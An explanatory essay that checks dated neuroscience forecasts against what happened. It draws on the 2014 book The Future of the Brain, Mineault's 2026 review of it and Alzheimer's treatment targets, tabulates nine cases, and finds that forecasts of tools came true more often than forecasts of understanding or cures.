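In November 2014 Gary Marcus and the neuroscientist Jeremy Freeman published *The Future of the Brain*, a collection of essays by leading researchers. In an article of the same name, Gholipour wrote at the time that the editors saw the book more as a time capsule than as a set of predictions. In August 2026 Mineault, who writes about neuroscience and AI, checked how the contributors' forecasts had turned out.

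The Allen Institute's contributors made the most accurate forecasts, though they were partly predicting their own work. They described plans to catalogue the brain's cell types by genes, shape and electrical behaviour, to map connections between areas, and to record how neurons respond to many different sights. The institute carried out these plans, and anyone can download the data. Mineault's explanation is that an organisation with a detailed roadmap and a budget can usually deliver what it plans.

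Other forecasts were right about the goal but wrong about the method. In his chapter, Zador proposed giving each neuron a random DNA barcode and reading the brain's wiring with a sequencing machine instead of a microscope. Nobody has mapped a whole brain's synapses that way, but barcodes have proved useful for tracing neurons under a microscope, as in E11 Bio's work on the mouse hippocampus. Mineault thinks this is a pattern, and that such forecasts helped by persuading people that the ability was worth having.

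Koch and Marcus wrote the afterword as a report by a time traveller from 2064. The traveller describes simulations that proved too weak and inaccurate, and a temporary loss of public support in the 2020s. The backlash did happen, but about a decade earlier than they predicted. Other contributors also misjudged the pace of change, and Mineault concludes that people are very bad at predicting technologies that improve exponentially. He also says that turning neuroscience into treatments "continues to be hard".

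### Tools, understanding and treatments

Governments have set dates for treatments too. In 2012 the US government adopted a national plan to prevent and effectively treat Alzheimer's by 2025. In 2013 the G8 health ministers set the same deadline for a cure or a disease-modifying treatment. Political targets like these tend to be optimistic, but they are among the few dated statements about the disease at the centre of the objection. Lecanemab and donanemab arrived before the deadline and slow the disease by less than a third, which might just meet the G8 target as worded but falls well short of the American one.

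Together with the earlier examples, that makes nine forecasts or targets that people can now judge.

| Subject | Who and when | What they expected | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | Allen Institute contributors, 2014 | Public atlases of cells and connections | Met |
| Tools | Adolphs, 2015 | Worm connectome, soon | Met |
| Tools | Adolphs, 2015 | Imaging 100,000 neurons by the millisecond, soon | Partly met |
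| Tools | Kurzweil, 1999 | $1,000 computer to match a brain by 2019 | Missed |
| Copying | Markram, 2009 | Emulated brain in ten years | Missed |
| Understanding | Koch, 1998 | Neural signature of consciousness by 2023 | Missed |
| Understanding | Kurzweil, 2005 | Models of intelligence drawn from the brain by the mid-2020s | Missed |
| Treatment | US government, 2012 | Alzheimer's preventable and treatable by 2025 | Missed |
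| Treatment | G8 ministers, 2013 | Cure or disease-modifying drug by 2025 | Partly met |

Forecasts of tools did best, with two met, one partly met and one missed. None of the forecasts in the other groups fully came true. Nine cases are too few for a precise comparison, and one of the two successes was easy to predict, since the worm's connectome was nearly complete when Adolphs wrote. But Mineault reached a similar view from the 2014 book, and there are good reasons to expect this pattern. A tool builder can divide the work into steps and estimate the cost of each. People can also agree on whether a map is finished, whereas a forecast of understanding may fail only because nobody accepts the explanation as good enough.

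Better tools do not automatically lead to understanding. Optogenetics, which lets researchers switch chosen neurons on and off with light, has won its developers a Nobel Prize. DT Next's *Optogenetics wins the Nobel* describes how neuroscientists learned, roughly in this order, to see the brain, measure its activity and control it. Better measurement has sometimes made the brain look more complicated. In 2025, researchers who recorded from many regions of animals' brains at once found that making a decision involves neurons well outside the areas usually associated with decisions. That fits Linden's view that understanding grows more slowly than the tools improve.

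Treatments have improved more than the Alzheimer's record suggests. Walter Koroshetz, who directed the US government's main institute for neurological research from 2015 to 2026, remembers when people described his specialty as "diagnose and adios". He calls some recent advances "almost miraculous" (Madanguit, 2026, *New Possibilities, New Responsibilities in Neuroscience*). Gene therapy can now change the course of spinal muscular atrophy, a disease that kills the nerve cells controlling muscles, and experimental implants have let some paralysed people communicate again.

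The first drug for spinal muscular atrophy was approved in 2016, about two decades after the gene behind the disease was identified in 1995. The gene for Huntington's has been known for slightly longer, but no approved drug slows that disease. This is partly because most patients with spinal muscular atrophy lack a working copy of one gene, so doctors can supply a replacement or boost a similar gene, whereas the faulty gene in Huntington's makes a harmful protein, which is harder to remove safely. Someone forecasting in 1995 could easily have expected effective treatments for both diseases at the same time. The neurologist Michael Fox told Science News that he wants to relieve disorders such as Parkinson's and depression by changing brain circuits, and that his deadline is "a decade from now".

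This record is a reason to distrust confident forecasts that scientists will understand thought within ten or twenty years. But it contains few dated forecasts by pessimists, so it can't show whether theirs would have been more accurate. Carandini was right about the Human Brain Project because he had a specific reason to think its method would fail, and he didn't need to estimate how long understanding the brain would take.

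The builders' forecast for the fly and the zebrafish is the next one people can check, between 2029 and 2034. They can settle whether it was right only if neuroscientists agree beforehand on what an emulated fly has to do.
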